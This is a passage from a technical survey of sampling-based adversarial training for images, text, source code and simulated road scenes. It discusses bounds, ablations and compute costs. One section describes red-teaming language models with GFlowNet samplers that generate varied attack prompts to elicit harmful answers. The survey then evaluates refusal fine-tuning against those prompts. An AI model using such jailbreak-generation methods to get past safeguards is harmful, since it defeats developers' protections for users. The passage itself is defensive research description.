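probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − (mean loss under the noise) / (lowest loss of any counter-example)

This is Markov's inequality. With cross-entropy, a counter-example has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, because the right label has a probability of at most one half. If the mean loss is 0.1, at most 0.1/0.69, or 14%, of the perturbations can be counter-examples, since a larger share would push the mean above 0.1. Zhang and colleagues give the same identity in an appendix, where the bracket becomes the expected loss under the noise.

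The second density therefore does not affect the bound. The bound rises when the average loss under Gaussian noise falls, and lowering that loss is ordinary training with noise added to the pictures. The bound is also weak for these networks. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Rice and colleagues had a mean loss of 0.733 under small random changes, so the lower bound on its average probabilistic robustness is only −6%.

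The guarantee is even odder with the constants that Zhang and colleagues used. With a distance constant of 0.3, the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 1.29 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). When cut off at 0 and 1, this noise is nearly uniform and would leave almost nothing of the original picture, whereas the noise in the tests is much milder.

### Weights that cancel the search

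PAT's weights come from importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from draws under another. The chain is meant to draw pictures with a density proportional to noise density × exp(c × loss). Weighting each draw in proportion to exp(−c × loss) cancels the second factor. With c = 1, a perturbation with a loss of 5 is 148 times as likely to be drawn as an equally close one with no loss, but it counts 1/148 as much.

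Theorem 5 of the paper shows that, with several draws per picture and exact weights, the training gradient converges to the average gradient under the noise. The method then becomes noise training that uses more computation to choose the noise. Importance sampling can still be worthwhile because it may estimate the same average with less random error, but it does not change what the network learns to resist.

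As tested, PAT instead draws one perturbation per picture and compares losses across the 256 pictures in a batch. Exact weights would then need an extra factor for each picture, which nobody can compute. Without that factor, the weights would nearly remove the hardest pictures from training, a problem that Zhang and colleagues call weight collapse. To avoid it, they replace c, which is 0.42, with a smoothing factor of 0.001, the value their appendix on the experiments confirms for the main runs.

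With a factor of 0.001, the weights hardly matter, because a picture with a loss of 5 gets exp(−0.005), or 99.5%, of the weight of a picture with a loss of 0. According to the appendix on the batch version, if PAT's chains sampled exactly, it would lower the logarithm of the mean of exp(0.419 × loss), divided by 0.419, with a slight change in how much each picture counts. Without the weights, 0.419 becomes 0.42. A small smoothing factor puts PAT near the loose end of the family of bounds in that appendix, far from the tight bound that motivated the method.

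In *PRBench*, a network trained on plain noise had 0.05% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, while PAT had 32.53%, so PAT behaves like a form of adversarial training with a milder attack. Its lower robust accuracy must come from the chain, although Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the weights, which are meant to stop the network from concentrating on extreme cases. PAT without weights has almost the same robust accuracy, at 32.15%, and PGD training with the weights added keeps 45.81%.

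### An ablation with almost equal weights

Zhang and colleagues report that removing the weights changes PAT's scores by up to 3.1 points, even though the weights differ so little that removing them should change almost nothing. They also added the weights to PGD training and to training on a one-step attack. The table gives probabilistic robustness at scale 0.2, first without and then with the weights. WRN is a Wide ResNet-50-2, a larger network.

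| Data and network | PAT | PGD | One-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 79.81 → 80.62 | 77.03 → 75.97 | 59.91 → 56.45 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN | 79.25 → 82.19 | 79.98 → 80.62 | 21.04 → 74.40 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.83 → 59.78 | 46.90 → 47.92 | 21.62 → 18.52 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN | 63.98 → 67.12 | 58.99 → 62.21 | 5.26 → 3.88 |

The gaps in the PAT column are more likely due to chance differences between training runs than to the weights, though Zhang and colleagues read them as evidence that the weights are essential. Small differences early in training can grow into different networks, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs or the spread between them. The code may also have used different settings for the runs without weights, which would explain the gaps too.

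With the one-step attack, adding the weights raised probabilistic robustness by 53 points and accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 42.63% for the larger network on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy stayed near zero in the other three cases. It looks like seven of the eight runs suffered the catastrophic overfitting that one-step training is prone to. Zhang and colleagues attribute the irregular results to the one-step attack's lack of exploration. If these runs used the same smoothing factor, luck is a much more plausible cause of the 53-point gain than a change of less than 1% in the weights.

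If the PAT column mostly reflects chance, two runs of the same method can differ by about three points, and most of PAT's leads over the best baselines are within that range. Its leads over PGD training on CIFAR-100, 12.9 and 8.1 points, are well outside it and probably real, though the mismatch in noise levels may explain them.

### Resisting most perturbations as a goal

Supporters of probabilistic robustness argue that worst-case training sacrifices too much clean accuracy to prevent very rare failures. Rice and colleagues write that the worst case can overestimate the risk from regions that have practically no volume. The worst case is not meaningful for Gaussian noise, because the noise has no outer limit and the worst perturbation can be arbitrarily far from the picture. Robey and colleagues add that worst-case training does not distinguish between common and rare perturbations, and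 they blame this for its loss of clean accuracy. In *PRBench*, worst-case training with PGD lowered clean accuracy by 11 points compared with ordinary training, while training on random noise lowered it by less than one.

Training on noise also generalizes better to new images. In *PRBench*, the PGD-trained network's probabilistic robustness at a noise level of 0.03 was 11.4 points higher on training images than on test images, compared with 4.8 points for noise training and 3.9 for CVaR. These gaps must include misclassified images, because adding 11.4 points to the PGD network's test score of 99.63% would give more than 100%. The gaps therefore partly reflect the difference in clean accuracy between training and test images.

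An attacker, however, looks for the failures that noise almost never hits, and their small volume does not make them hard to find. In the linear example, a classifier that only just resists 99% of perturbations fails against an attack with 5% of the permitted strength if the attacker knows the right direction, which the gradient supplies. The noise-trained network in *PRBench* resisted at least 99% of perturbations for 94.9% of the images it classified correctly, but AutoAttack made it misclassify all of them.

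A network with a high probabilistic score has some protection against an attacker who can only guess, depending on how many attempts the attacker makes. If 1% of perturbations fool the network, such an attacker needs about 100 tries on average. A tolerance of 1% is therefore weak security even against guessing when attempts are easy to make.

In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues offer what they call a bold hypothesis, that there may be little need for separate methods for probabilistic robustness because strong worst-case training already makes it high. This is reasonable where an attacker is possible or the noise is strong, because PGD-type training does well against both. It is less convincing where sensor noise is mild and there is no attacker. In that case, the clean accuracy lost to PGD training means more errors on ordinary pictures, and plain noise training made fewer errors over all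 images.

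## Training experiments on text, source code and simulated scenes

PGD works well on images because a pixel's brightness can change slightly, whereas a word can only be swapped for another word. A language network converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a small step along the gradient almost always ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any word. The names in a program and the choice of car in a simulated street are discrete in the same way.

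Validity is also harder to preserve in text and code than in images. A photograph changed by at most 8/255 per pixel still shows the same thing, but changing one word can make a sentence ungrammatical or alter its meaning, and can stop a program from compiling. The Metropolis–Hastings step still works because it compares the target density at two points. The move between them can be of any size or kind, and the density can be low or zero for invalid inputs.

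This makes the case for sampling over gradient attacks stronger than it is for pixels. But greedy search (keep the single most damaging change at each step), beam search (keep several) and genetic search (keep a population of altered inputs and mutate them) also work without gradients, so sampling has to outperform them too.

Most of the training experiments here are also simpler than adversarial training on images. Researchers generate counter-examples once, against a trained network, then add them to the training data and train again. The retrained network may have new weaknesses, and its training data contain no counter-examples that expose them.

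### Replacing, inserting and deleting words

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, attack text classifiers with a Metropolis–Hastings chain that they call MHA. (Huangzhao Zhang led this work and the study of source code below, and is a different person from Andi Zhang and Yi Zhang.) The target density for a sentence x is proportional to

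[probability of x under a language model] × [probability that the classifier gives x a chosen wrong label]

The first factor is larger for more fluent text, and the second is larger when the model gives the wrong label a higher probability. Suppose a new word raises the probability of the wrong label from 0.02 to 0.5, a factor of 25. If the new sentence is a tenth as probable as the old one, the product rises by a factor of 2.5, and a chain with symmetric proposals accepts the change. If the word is so odd that the new sentence is only a thousandth as probable, the product falls to a fortieth of its old value, and the chain nearly always rejects the change.

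The chain goes through the sentence word by word and returns to the beginning when it reaches the end. At each word it makes one of three proposals, with preset probabilities:

- **Replace.** Two language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, pick the 30 words that best fit the surrounding text. The algorithm draws one of them in proportion to the target density of the resulting sentence.
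- **Insert.** The algorithm puts in a random word and then replaces it in the same way.
- **Delete.** The algorithm removes the word.

A second version of MHA also uses the classifier's gradient. It favours candidate words whose embeddings differ from the old word's in the direction the gradient indicates. It only replaces words, because the gradient of an insertion or deletion is hard to compute.

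Convergence to the target density, which the samplers for pixels fail to reach, would spoil MHA's attack because that density does not depend on the original sentence. A chain that ran long enough could produce any fluent text that the classifier puts in a different class from the original. If the original is a favourable film review, the easiest such text is an ordinary unfavourable review, which the classifier labels correctly. MHA avoids this by making at most 200 proposals and stopping once the label changes. For film reviews, it also cannot change words such as "great" and "not".

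Later work tries to keep the changes small. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) argues that MHA cannot control how much of the text it changes and that its gradient-free version proposes ineffective candidate words. *Frauds Bargain Attack* (2023) also runs a Metropolis–Hastings chain over words, but it keeps only the successful sentence with the smallest change, which makes the sampler a search for a single best input.

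Zhang and colleagues compared MHA with a genetic attack on two data sets. IMDB contains film reviews labelled positive or negative. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Every attack could run the classifier at most 6,000 times per text. Perplexity measures how improbable the altered text is under a language model, so lower perplexity means more fluent text.

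| Data | Attack | Success (%) | Average classifier runs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Genetic | 98.7 | 1,427.5 | 421.1 |
| IMDB | MHA | 98.7 | 1,372.1 | 385.6 |
| IMDB | MHA with gradient | 99.9 | 748.2 | 375.3 |
| SNLI | Genetic | 76.8 | 971.9 | 834.1 |
| SNLI | MHA | 86.6 | 681.7 | 358.8 |
| SNLI | MHA with gradient | 88.6 | 525.0 | 332.4 |

On the film reviews, sampling without gradients does no better than genetic search and saves only 4% of the classifier runs. Adding the gradient nearly halves the number of runs. So even for text, adding the gradient saves more runs than switching from genetic search to sampling.

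MHA's lead of almost ten points over the genetic attack on SNLI is hard to interpret because the two attacks follow different rules. The genetic attack swaps in words with similar embeddings, while MHA may use any word that fits the sentence. In one published example, the first sentence describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth, and the second puts a device near his mouth. MHA changes the second sentence to put the device near his car. The classifier then changes its answer from "implied" to "neither", which is correct, so the altered pair isn't a counter-example. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such replacements change the meaning. Three volunteers checked the labels of 40 film reviews and found that 97% to 99% of the successes were genuine. For SNLI they ranked only fluency, so it isn't known how much of MHA's lead comes from cases where the classifier was right to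 change its answer.

Zhang and colleagues added counter-examples from one attack to the IMDB training set, trained a network from scratch and ran all three attacks on it. The table gives each attack's success rate in percent, so a lower rate means a more robust network.

| Counter-examples added to training | Genetic attack | MHA | MHA with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.9 |
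| Genetic | 93.8 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| MHA | 93.0 | 95.7 | 99.7 |
| MHA with gradient | 92.4 | 97.5 | 100.0 |

Retraining leaves every network almost defenceless. Even the network trained on MHA's own counter-examples resists MHA on only 4.3% of reviews, up from 1.3%.

The experiment does test networks against attacks they were not trained on. Training on MHA's counter-examples lowers the genetic attack's success rate by about six points, whereas training on genetic counter-examples does not lower MHA's. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to fluency. They argue that an unfluent counter-example is unlike any real sentence, so a network can learn it without changing its answers on real sentences. This is plausible, but if it is right, MHA's counter-examples should also be clearly better than genetic ones as training data against the genetic attack, and their advantage there is at most 1.4 points.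 Chance could easily produce a difference of that size if the test used 1,000 reviews, as the first comparison did.

On SNLI, adding 250 counter-examples from the gradient version raised clean accuracy slightly, from 58.9% to 60.0% with 10,000 training pairs and from 73.0% to 73.5% with 100,000. Genetic counter-examples did equally well with the larger training set, at 73.6%.

### Renaming variables in programs

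Renaming a variable consistently does not change what a program does, so there is no doubt that the modified program keeps its label. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, use this in an attack called the Metropolis–Hastings Modifier (MHM). They attacked classifiers that identify which of 104 programming exercises a C or C++ program solves.

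The target density is zero for programs that break the rules of the language. For the rest it is proportional to the probability of a wrong answer, which is one minus the probability of the right exercise. One move works as follows:

1. Pick at random a variable or function that the program declares.
2. Pick at random a new name that the program does not already use.
3. Rename it throughout, and accept the result with probability min( 1, new probability of a wrong answer / old probability of a wrong answer ).

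If renaming lowers the probability of the right exercise from 0.99 to 0.97, the probability of a wrong answer triples from 0.01 to 0.03, so the chain always accepts the renaming.

This density favours counter-examples only mildly. Suppose one renaming in 10,000 fools the classifier completely, and the others leave the probability of a wrong answer at 0.01. Each counter-example is 100 times as probable as a harmless renaming, but a converged chain would still spend only 1% of its time on counter-examples. The attack doesn't need a larger share, because it saves every counter-example the chain visits and one is enough to succeed.

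Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on 1,000 programs for each of two networks. MHM made the LSTM, which reads a program as a sequence of symbols, give a wrong answer on 71.3% of them. ASTNN, which reads the program's syntax tree, is more accurate on unaltered programs (98.2% against 92.9%) but gave a wrong answer on 92.1% under attack. All of MHM's altered programs were valid. A genetic attack made the LSTM give a wrong answer on 92.5% of programs, but only 11.1% of these altered programs were valid, so its success rate counting only valid programs was 10.3%.

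This is a poor comparison between sampling and genetic search because the genetic attack ignored the rules of the programming language while it ran. A genetic search limited to renaming would also have produced only valid programs. The result therefore shows how much valid moves matter, but not which search method uses them better. The running times also differed, with the genetic attack taking several days and MHM several hours.

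Zhang and colleagues added 2,000 of MHM's counter-examples to the 38,924 programs in the training set and retrained both networks from scratch. The last column gives an approximate robust accuracy, calculated as clean accuracy times the share of programs on which the attack fails.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | MHM success (%) | Approximate robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 92.9 → 94.0 | 71.3 → 46.4 | 27 → 50 |
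| ASTNN | 98.2 → 98.1 | 92.1 → 54.7 | 8 → 44 |

These gains are far larger than those for film reviews, and clean accuracy barely drops. But Zhang and colleagues retested the networks only with MHM, the attack that supplied the training data. A greedy attack that tried many names for each variable and kept the most damaging one might succeed on more programs than MHM does.

Their explanation for the gains is that programmers tend to choose names that reveal the exercise, and the classifier learns to rely on them. One program in the data set, for example, has a variable called "sushu", which is Chinese for "prime number" in Latin letters. Training on renamed programs stops the classifier from relying on such names. If this is right, random renaming during training should do the same, without querying a classifier or running a Markov chain.

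Replacing the declared names with v1, v2 and so on, in order of appearance, in a preprocessing step would be an exact defence. No renaming could then change the classifier's answer, so robust accuracy against MHM would equal clean accuracy. Clean accuracy would probably fall somewhat, because the names carry information. Zhang and colleagues already replace strings and numbers with placeholders. The experiment lacks a comparison with random renaming and with placeholder names, so it can't show that searching for damaging names helps.

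*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) raises a different objection, that people find MHM's new names unnatural and developers would not accept the resulting code. This matters if a person reviews the program before it reaches the classifier, but less if the system is automated and unsupervised.

### Sampling simulated road scenes

A simulated scene can have so few parameters that researchers can sample counter-examples exactly. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that pastes one to three cars onto a picture of a road. Fourteen numbers determine the result: the background, the number and models of the cars, their positions, and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. The user marks the area of each road where a car may stand, which keeps the scenes physically possible. The right answer for every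 picture is known because the program placed the cars.

The network under test, squeezeDet, draws boxes around the cars it detects. Precision is the share of its boxes that match a real car, and recall is the share of real cars that it finds. Dreossi and colleagues count a picture as a counter-example if precision or recall is below 0.75. They sample scenes, keep the counter-examples, add half of them to the training set and retrain the network. They use the other half as a test set.

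They compared four ways of drawing scenes:

- uniform random sampling
- a Halton sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random draws do
- the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts a distribution towards the draws that cause failures
- uniform sampling with a minimum distance between counter-examples, to force variety

None of these uses a Markov chain. Uniform sampling found 103 counter-examples in 10,000 draws, or about 1%. Keeping only those gives independent, uniform draws from the set of all counter-examples, with no need for burn-in or checks on mixing. This is practical only because counter-examples are this common.

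Each sampler supplied 750 counter-examples for training, on top of 1,500 ordinary pictures. The table gives precision and recall in percent, averaged over five experiments. The mixed test set contains counter-examples from all four samplers.

| Added to training | Precision, mixed set | Recall, mixed set | Precision, cross-entropy set | Recall, cross-entropy set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.1 | 76.3 | 37.2 | 48.7 |
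| Cropped, flipped and blurred pictures | 69.9 | 81.4 | 39.2 | 51.2 |
| Uniform counter-examples | 77.0 | 88.2 | 58.9 | 72.4 |
| Halton counter-examples | 79.8 | 88.3 | 56.4 | 66.9 |
| Cross-entropy counter-examples | 78.4 | 78.7 | 61.4 | 70.1 |
| Counter-examples kept apart | 76.7 | 88.2 | 60.6 | 72.0 |

Training on counter-examples clearly works better than ordinary augmentation, and much of the benefit carries over to failures found by a different sampler. On the cross-entropy set, training on counter-examples from uniform sampling raises precision by 22 points, nearly as much as training on cross-entropy counter-examples. This is a fair test of an unseen sampler, but all four samplers draw from the same simple renderer, and no test used real photographs.

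The choice of test pictures somewhat inflates these gains. The original network failed on all of them, so a network retrained from another random start, with no new data, would probably do better on them too. Counter-examples raised precision by 14 to 16 points, while ordinary augmentation by cropping, flipping and blurring raised it by 4.9 points on average across the test sets. Unless that augmentation did harm, the choice of pictures accounts for roughly 4.9 points at most.

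The experiment lacks a comparison with 750 new random pictures, which would show whether the gain comes from the failures or simply from fresh scenes. The failures are probably the more useful addition, since the original network handles about 99% of random scenes well enough.

Dreossi and colleagues attribute the Halton sequence's good results to the variety of its pictures. But keeping the counter-examples apart to force variety did no better than uniform sampling on the mixed set, so variety is a doubtful explanation. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit that implements this augmentation method, describes a trade-off between samplers. Passive samplers, which ignore earlier results, are suited to finding varied pictures, while active samplers find similar counter-examples efficiently. The cross-entropy method is active, and its low recall on the mixed set may result from concentrating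 on one kind of failure.

Dreossi and colleagues repeated the cycle with uniform sampling to see whether the network would eventually stop failing. The table shows the most accurate network from each round.

| Round | Hours to find counter-examples | Precision on them before retraining | After retraining | Precision on ordinary test pictures after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 69.6 | 82.0 | 98.8 |
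| 2 | 14 | 59.2 | 82.2 | 99.0 |
| 3 | 26 | 53.1 | 87.9 | 99.7 |

The researchers stopped a fourth search after more than 50 hours. Failures became rarer over the rounds of retraining. Each retrained network handled most of the failures from its own round but still had others, on which its precision was even lower.

Dreossi and colleagues treat the growing search time as an informal measure of assurance. This is sound for uniform sampling, because the time needed to find a given number of failures is inversely proportional to the share of scenes that cause failure. If each search looked for a similar number of failures, this share roughly halved from one round to the next. The share measures probabilistic robustness, which suits road scenes that nobody arranges to deceive the network.

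Past failures can also guide the sampler. Dreossi and colleagues logged the car models, backgrounds, positions and lighting in each counter-example and looked for patterns. In one set of 500, a forest road with a white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera appeared 13 times. Restricting the sampler to combinations that often caused failures raised its yield from 103 to 329 counter-examples per 10,000 draws. Training on 250 of these gave 76.6% precision and 88.1% recall on the mixed set, about the same as training on 750 counter-examples found by uniform sampling.

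### Weighting image transformations by their loss

In *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning*, Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro (2022) use a Metropolis–Hastings chain to choose among standard image transformations, such as rotations and translations. They aim for clean accuracy and report no attack tests, but they compare the sampler with uniform draws within the same training method, a control that most studies of sampled training lack.

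The target density is proportional to the loss on the transformed image, as in DALE. It is farther from uniform than for small pixel changes, because a rotation or a crop can change the loss a lot. The chain starts at a random transformation. At each step it draws a new one uniformly, independently of the current one, and accepts it with probability min(1, new loss / current loss). Each proposal needs one run of the network and no gradient.

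Hounie and colleagues take only two steps, which can be enough for a density this mild. Suppose half of all transformations give a loss of 1 and the other half a loss of 3. The target density puts 75% of the probability on the higher-loss half. The chain has a 50% probability of starting in that half, and the probability of being there rises to 67% after one step and 72% after two.

The method samples common difficulties but would miss the rare ones that an attacker looks for. If one transformation in 1,000 has a loss 100 times that of each of the others, the chain should be at that transformation 9% of the time, but after two steps it is there only about 0.3% of the time.

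Training minimises the loss on unaltered images, subject to a limit ε on the average loss under the sampled transformations. DALE gives the two losses the opposite roles, but it adjusts the weight on the limited loss in the same way. If the network already meets the limit, the weight falls to zero and the transformations no longer influence training.

Hounie and colleagues compared their method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with TrivialAugment, which draws transformations uniformly and has no constraint. They used a standard and a wider set of transformations. Their method had higher clean accuracy in eight of ten comparisons, with differences from −0.1 to +1.3 percentage points. The largest gain came on CIFAR-100 with the smaller network and the wider set, where their method reached 81.19% and TrivialAugment 79.86%.

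The more direct comparison kept the constraint but replaced the chain with uniform draws. At the same ε, the chain gave lower average test error over five runs on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The gap was largest at ε = 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and ε = 2.1 for CIFAR-100.

The same limit ε is easier to meet with uniform draws than with the chain, because uniform draws have a lower average loss. At the two values of ε where the gap was largest, the weight had fallen to zero by the end of training with uniform draws but stayed above zero with the chain. Part of the gap therefore comes from comparing training with transformations to training that had stopped using them. A fairer comparison would choose the best ε for each sampler separately.

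### Sampling attack prompts for language models

Large language models learn to refuse harmful requests, and an attack prompt is a text that makes a model answer anyway. Developers search for these prompts, a practice called red-teaming, and then fine-tune the model to refuse them. An attacker model trained only to maximise its success tends to repeat one prompt that works, so fine-tuning on its output would teach the target model to refuse little beyond that prompt.

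*Active Attacks* (2025), *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) and *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) all use generative flow networks (GFlowNets) to keep the prompts varied. A GFlowNet is a learned sampler. It generates outputs with probability proportional to a reward, which for red-teaming depends on how harmful the target model's response is. One common training rule, trajectory balance, lowers the squared error

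[ log Z + log p(x) − log R(x) ]²

for each generated prompt x. Here p(x) is the generator's probability of producing the prompt, R(x) is the reward, and Z is a learned estimate of the total reward over all prompts. If the error is zero for every prompt, then p(x) = R(x)/Z, as intended.

The total reward, Z, is as hard to estimate for prompts as for pixels. *Stable-GFlowNet* uses a contrastive form of the rule. The basic contrastive rule compares two prompts so that log Z cancels, much as the normalising constant cancels in the Metropolis–Hastings ratio. If two prompts have rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, the generator should produce them in the ratio 3 to 2. If it produces the first nine times as often as the second, training shifts probability towards the second. An attacker that maximised the average reward would drop the second prompt.

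The proportions are right only for the kinds of prompt the generator has produced. If it never produces a certain kind, training on its own output provides no error signal for that kind, so a GFlowNet can miss a region of successful attacks just as a Markov chain can.

*Active Attacks* compares its prompts with those of other red-teaming methods on four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. It reports that its prompts are consistently harmful and cover a wider range of categories than those of the other methods. *Stable-GFlowNet* reports the number of unique attacks as well as the success rate over 1,024 generated prompts, since a success rate alone does not measure variety.

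The training test in *Stable-GFlowNet* is well suited to measuring defence against unseen attacks. It fine-tunes the target model on prompts from one red-teaming method, each paired with a fixed refusal, then attacks the tuned model with prompts from the other methods. These include Jailbreak-R1, which trains its attacker by reinforcement learning, and Rainbow Teaming, which searches for prompts across a fixed list of styles and topics. If tuning on sampled prompts blocked the optimised ones, but tuning on optimised prompts failed to block the sampled ones, that would be good evidence for sampling. However, the attackers have unequal resources. Jailbreak-R1 is the only one that has 8 billion parameters and was trained against eight different models, so *Stable-GFlowNet* treats it as a reference point rather than a direct competitor.

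Blocked attacks alone are also not enough to show that the tuning worked. Every example in the tuning data ends in the same refusal, and a model that learned to refuse all requests would resist every attack but be useless. In the image experiments, clean accuracy would reveal such a loss of usefulness. The equivalent test for a language model is how often it refuses harmless requests, especially ones that resemble the attack prompts in wording or topic, and how well it answers the rest.

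## What sampling costs during training

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into finding perturbations, and a sampler usually needs more computation than PGD does. Sampling should therefore be judged on computation as well as accuracy. If a sampler takes ten times as long to gain one point of robust accuracy, training a larger network with PGD may be a better use of the same hardware.

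### Counting passes through the network

Computation during training can be measured in forward-backward passes, each of which computes the network's output for an image and then the gradient of the loss. Plain training takes one pass per image for each weight update. PGD training with T steps takes T + 1, because each step requires a gradient with respect to the image and the update requires one with respect to the weights. Drawing a chain of S successive samples, with T steps each, and training only on the last takes S × T + 1 passes. Training on all S samples takes S × T + S.

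Path sampling with m samples, each taking L leapfrog steps, needs m × L passes, plus up to m more for the weight gradients. Rice and colleagues write that the number of samples makes training with path sampling "less computationally feasible".

| Training method | Passes per weight update | Relative to 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0.09 |
| One-step attack | 2 | 0.18 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 1 |
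| DALE, 10 steps | 12 | 1.1 |
| Path sampling, 25 × 2 (MNIST training) | 50 to 75 | 5 to 7 |
| HMCAM with its attack settings, 2 × 50 | 101 | 9 |
| PAT, 100 steps | 101 | 9 |
| Path sampling, 50 × 10 (CIFAR-10 measurement) | 500 to 550 | 45 to 50 |

DALE needs one more pass than PGD because it also trains on the unaltered image. The table includes HMCAM and the longer version of path sampling only for comparison, because those settings were used to attack or evaluate trained networks.

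Counting one forward and one backward pass as a unit gives only a rough measure of compute. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so a gradient-free proposal, which needs only the loss, takes about a third of a unit. An attack step does not need the gradients for the weights, and code that skips them saves about a third of the compute in each step. The acceptance test adds almost no compute because the chain has already computed both losses, but every rejection wastes the passes used for the proposal.

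Robey and colleagues say that PRL, which trains on the worst few of many random draws, uses considerably less compute than adversarial training. PRL needs no gradients with respect to the image, but it takes a fresh set of draws each time it adjusts its threshold. With 20 draws per adjustment and five adjustments, it would run 100 forward passes, or about 33 units, before the weight update, three times as much compute as 10-step PGD. Taking the 20 draws once and sorting them by loss would use about 8 units, including the backward passes for the worst two. The saving therefore depends on keeping the numbers of draws and adjustments small.

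### How chain length grows with the number of pixels

In theory, the number of steps a chain needs between nearly independent draws grows with d, the number of values that can vary. In classical results for simple targets, it is of order d for random-walk Metropolis, d^(1/3) for Langevin sampling with an acceptance test, and d^(1/4) for HMC.

| Images | d | Random walk | Langevin | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
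| MNIST | 784 | 784 | 9 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 3,072 | 15 | 7 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 150,528 | 53 | 20 |

These figures omit constant factors, which can be large. They also omit burn-in, the steps the chain takes before it reaches its target density.

The exponents follow from how far a chain can move at once without too many rejections. If a random walk changes every pixel by a typical amount s, measured relative to the width of the density, the change to each pixel lowers the log density by an average amount proportional to s². The total drop over d pixels is then proportional to d × s², so s has to shrink in proportion to 1/√d to keep the total from growing with d. A random walk needs about 1/s² moves to cross the density, so the number of moves is proportional to d.

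In Langevin sampling, the gradient cancels the largest errors and leaves a total error of order s³√d, so the chain can use steps of order d^(−1/6). It then needs about 1/s² steps to cross, which is of order d^(1/3). In HMC, the leapfrog error is of order s²√d, so the steps can be of order d^(−1/4). HMC also keeps moving in one direction instead of wandering, so it crosses in about 1/s steps, which is of order d^(1/4).

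The HMC figure may not apply to neural networks. If it did, with a small constant, an independent draw for a CIFAR-10 image would take about as much computation as a short PGD run, which would make sampling practical. But the classical results assume that the target is a product of identical, smooth densities, one for each pixel. A network's loss depends on combinations of pixels, so the target can be much narrower in some directions than in others. If it is 0.001 wide in one direction and 0.03 wide in another, the leapfrog steps have to be about 0.001 long to stay accurate, and crossing the wide direction takes about 30 of them, whatever the value of d.

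Many networks also use units that switch on and off abruptly. The gradient jumps at each switch, which weakens the cancellation of errors that Langevin sampling and HMC rely on.

A random walk that rejects every move outside the perturbation set scales even worse. A move keeps all d pixels inside the set reasonably often only if s is of order 1/d, so without reflection at the boundary the number of moves grows as d², which is about 9 million for a CIFAR-10 image. Reflection does not help the walk cross between separate peaks of loss, which takes time that grows exponentially with the depth of the dip between them.

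Poppelaars and van Daalen (2026), in *Choosing the right MCMC sampler*, compared gradient-free samplers on artificial landscapes. The landscapes with many peaks had three, five and eight dimensions. Differential evolution, which runs many chains at once and moves each one along the difference between two others, performed best. This method is awkward for images because it can only move chains in directions that the chains already span. Spanning every direction in the space of CIFAR-10 images would take more than 3,000 chains.

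Poppelaars and van Daalen also ran an optimiser from the best points their samplers found. It consistently found better points, and the gain grew with the number of dimensions. This is a reason to follow sampling with gradient ascent when the trainer mainly wants high-loss inputs.

### Measured training times

Wang and colleagues timed CAT against the other training methods in their experiments. The table lists the length of each full training run in minutes. PGD training used ten steps per update on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet.

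| Data and network | Plain | PGD | Free | YOPO | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Preact-ResNet18 | 47 | 132 | 110 | 66 | 114 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet34 | 212 | 2,602 | 646 | 457 | 672 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 1,437 | 8,928 | 2,745 | – | 2,992 |

CAT takes 14% less time than PGD training on the smallest network, 74% less on the Wide ResNet34 and 66% less on ImageNet. Free adversarial training is slightly faster than CAT in all three cases, and YOPO is faster than both. Neither Free nor YOPO samples from a target density, so the savings do not depend on sampling.

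Most of the saving on the Wide ResNet34 probably comes from a shorter training schedule. PGD training ran for 105 epochs (an epoch is one round through the training data) with 11 passes per image in each, for a total of 1,155. Free ran for 40 epochs and repeated each batch eight times, for a total of 320 passes, because each pass provides the gradient for updating both the network and the counter-examples. The measured times fit these counts well. If plain training also ran for 105 epochs, one pass over all the images took about 2.0 minutes. At that rate, PGD training would take about 2,330 minutes and Free would take 646, which is exactly the published figure for Free.

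Cutting PGD training to 40 epochs would shorten it to about 990 minutes. CAT would then save about a third of the time instead of three quarters. The shorter PGD run might produce a more robust network, because robust overfitting usually begins in the later epochs. It would need its own learning-rate schedule, though.

On the smaller network, 40 epochs of PGD training would take about 50 minutes, less than half of CAT's time. But the times for this network are hard to reconcile with any count of passes. PGD training took only 2.8 times as long as plain training, although it needs 11 times as many passes per update. Data loading and other fixed overhead may explain part of the mismatch.

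On ImageNet, Free ran for a quarter of the normal schedule but repeated each batch four times, so it made about as many weight updates as plain training, with one pass per update. Two-step PGD needs three passes per update and took 3.3 times as long as Free, so the shared gradient accounts for nearly all of the difference in training time. CAT, which follows the same shortened schedule, took only 9% longer than Free.

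### Cheaper chains and what they give up

CAT saves computation mainly by carrying each chain over from one weight update to the next. As a result, several updates in a row use the same images with similar perturbations. Each update also changes the distribution the chain is meant to sample from, so the chain always lags behind it.

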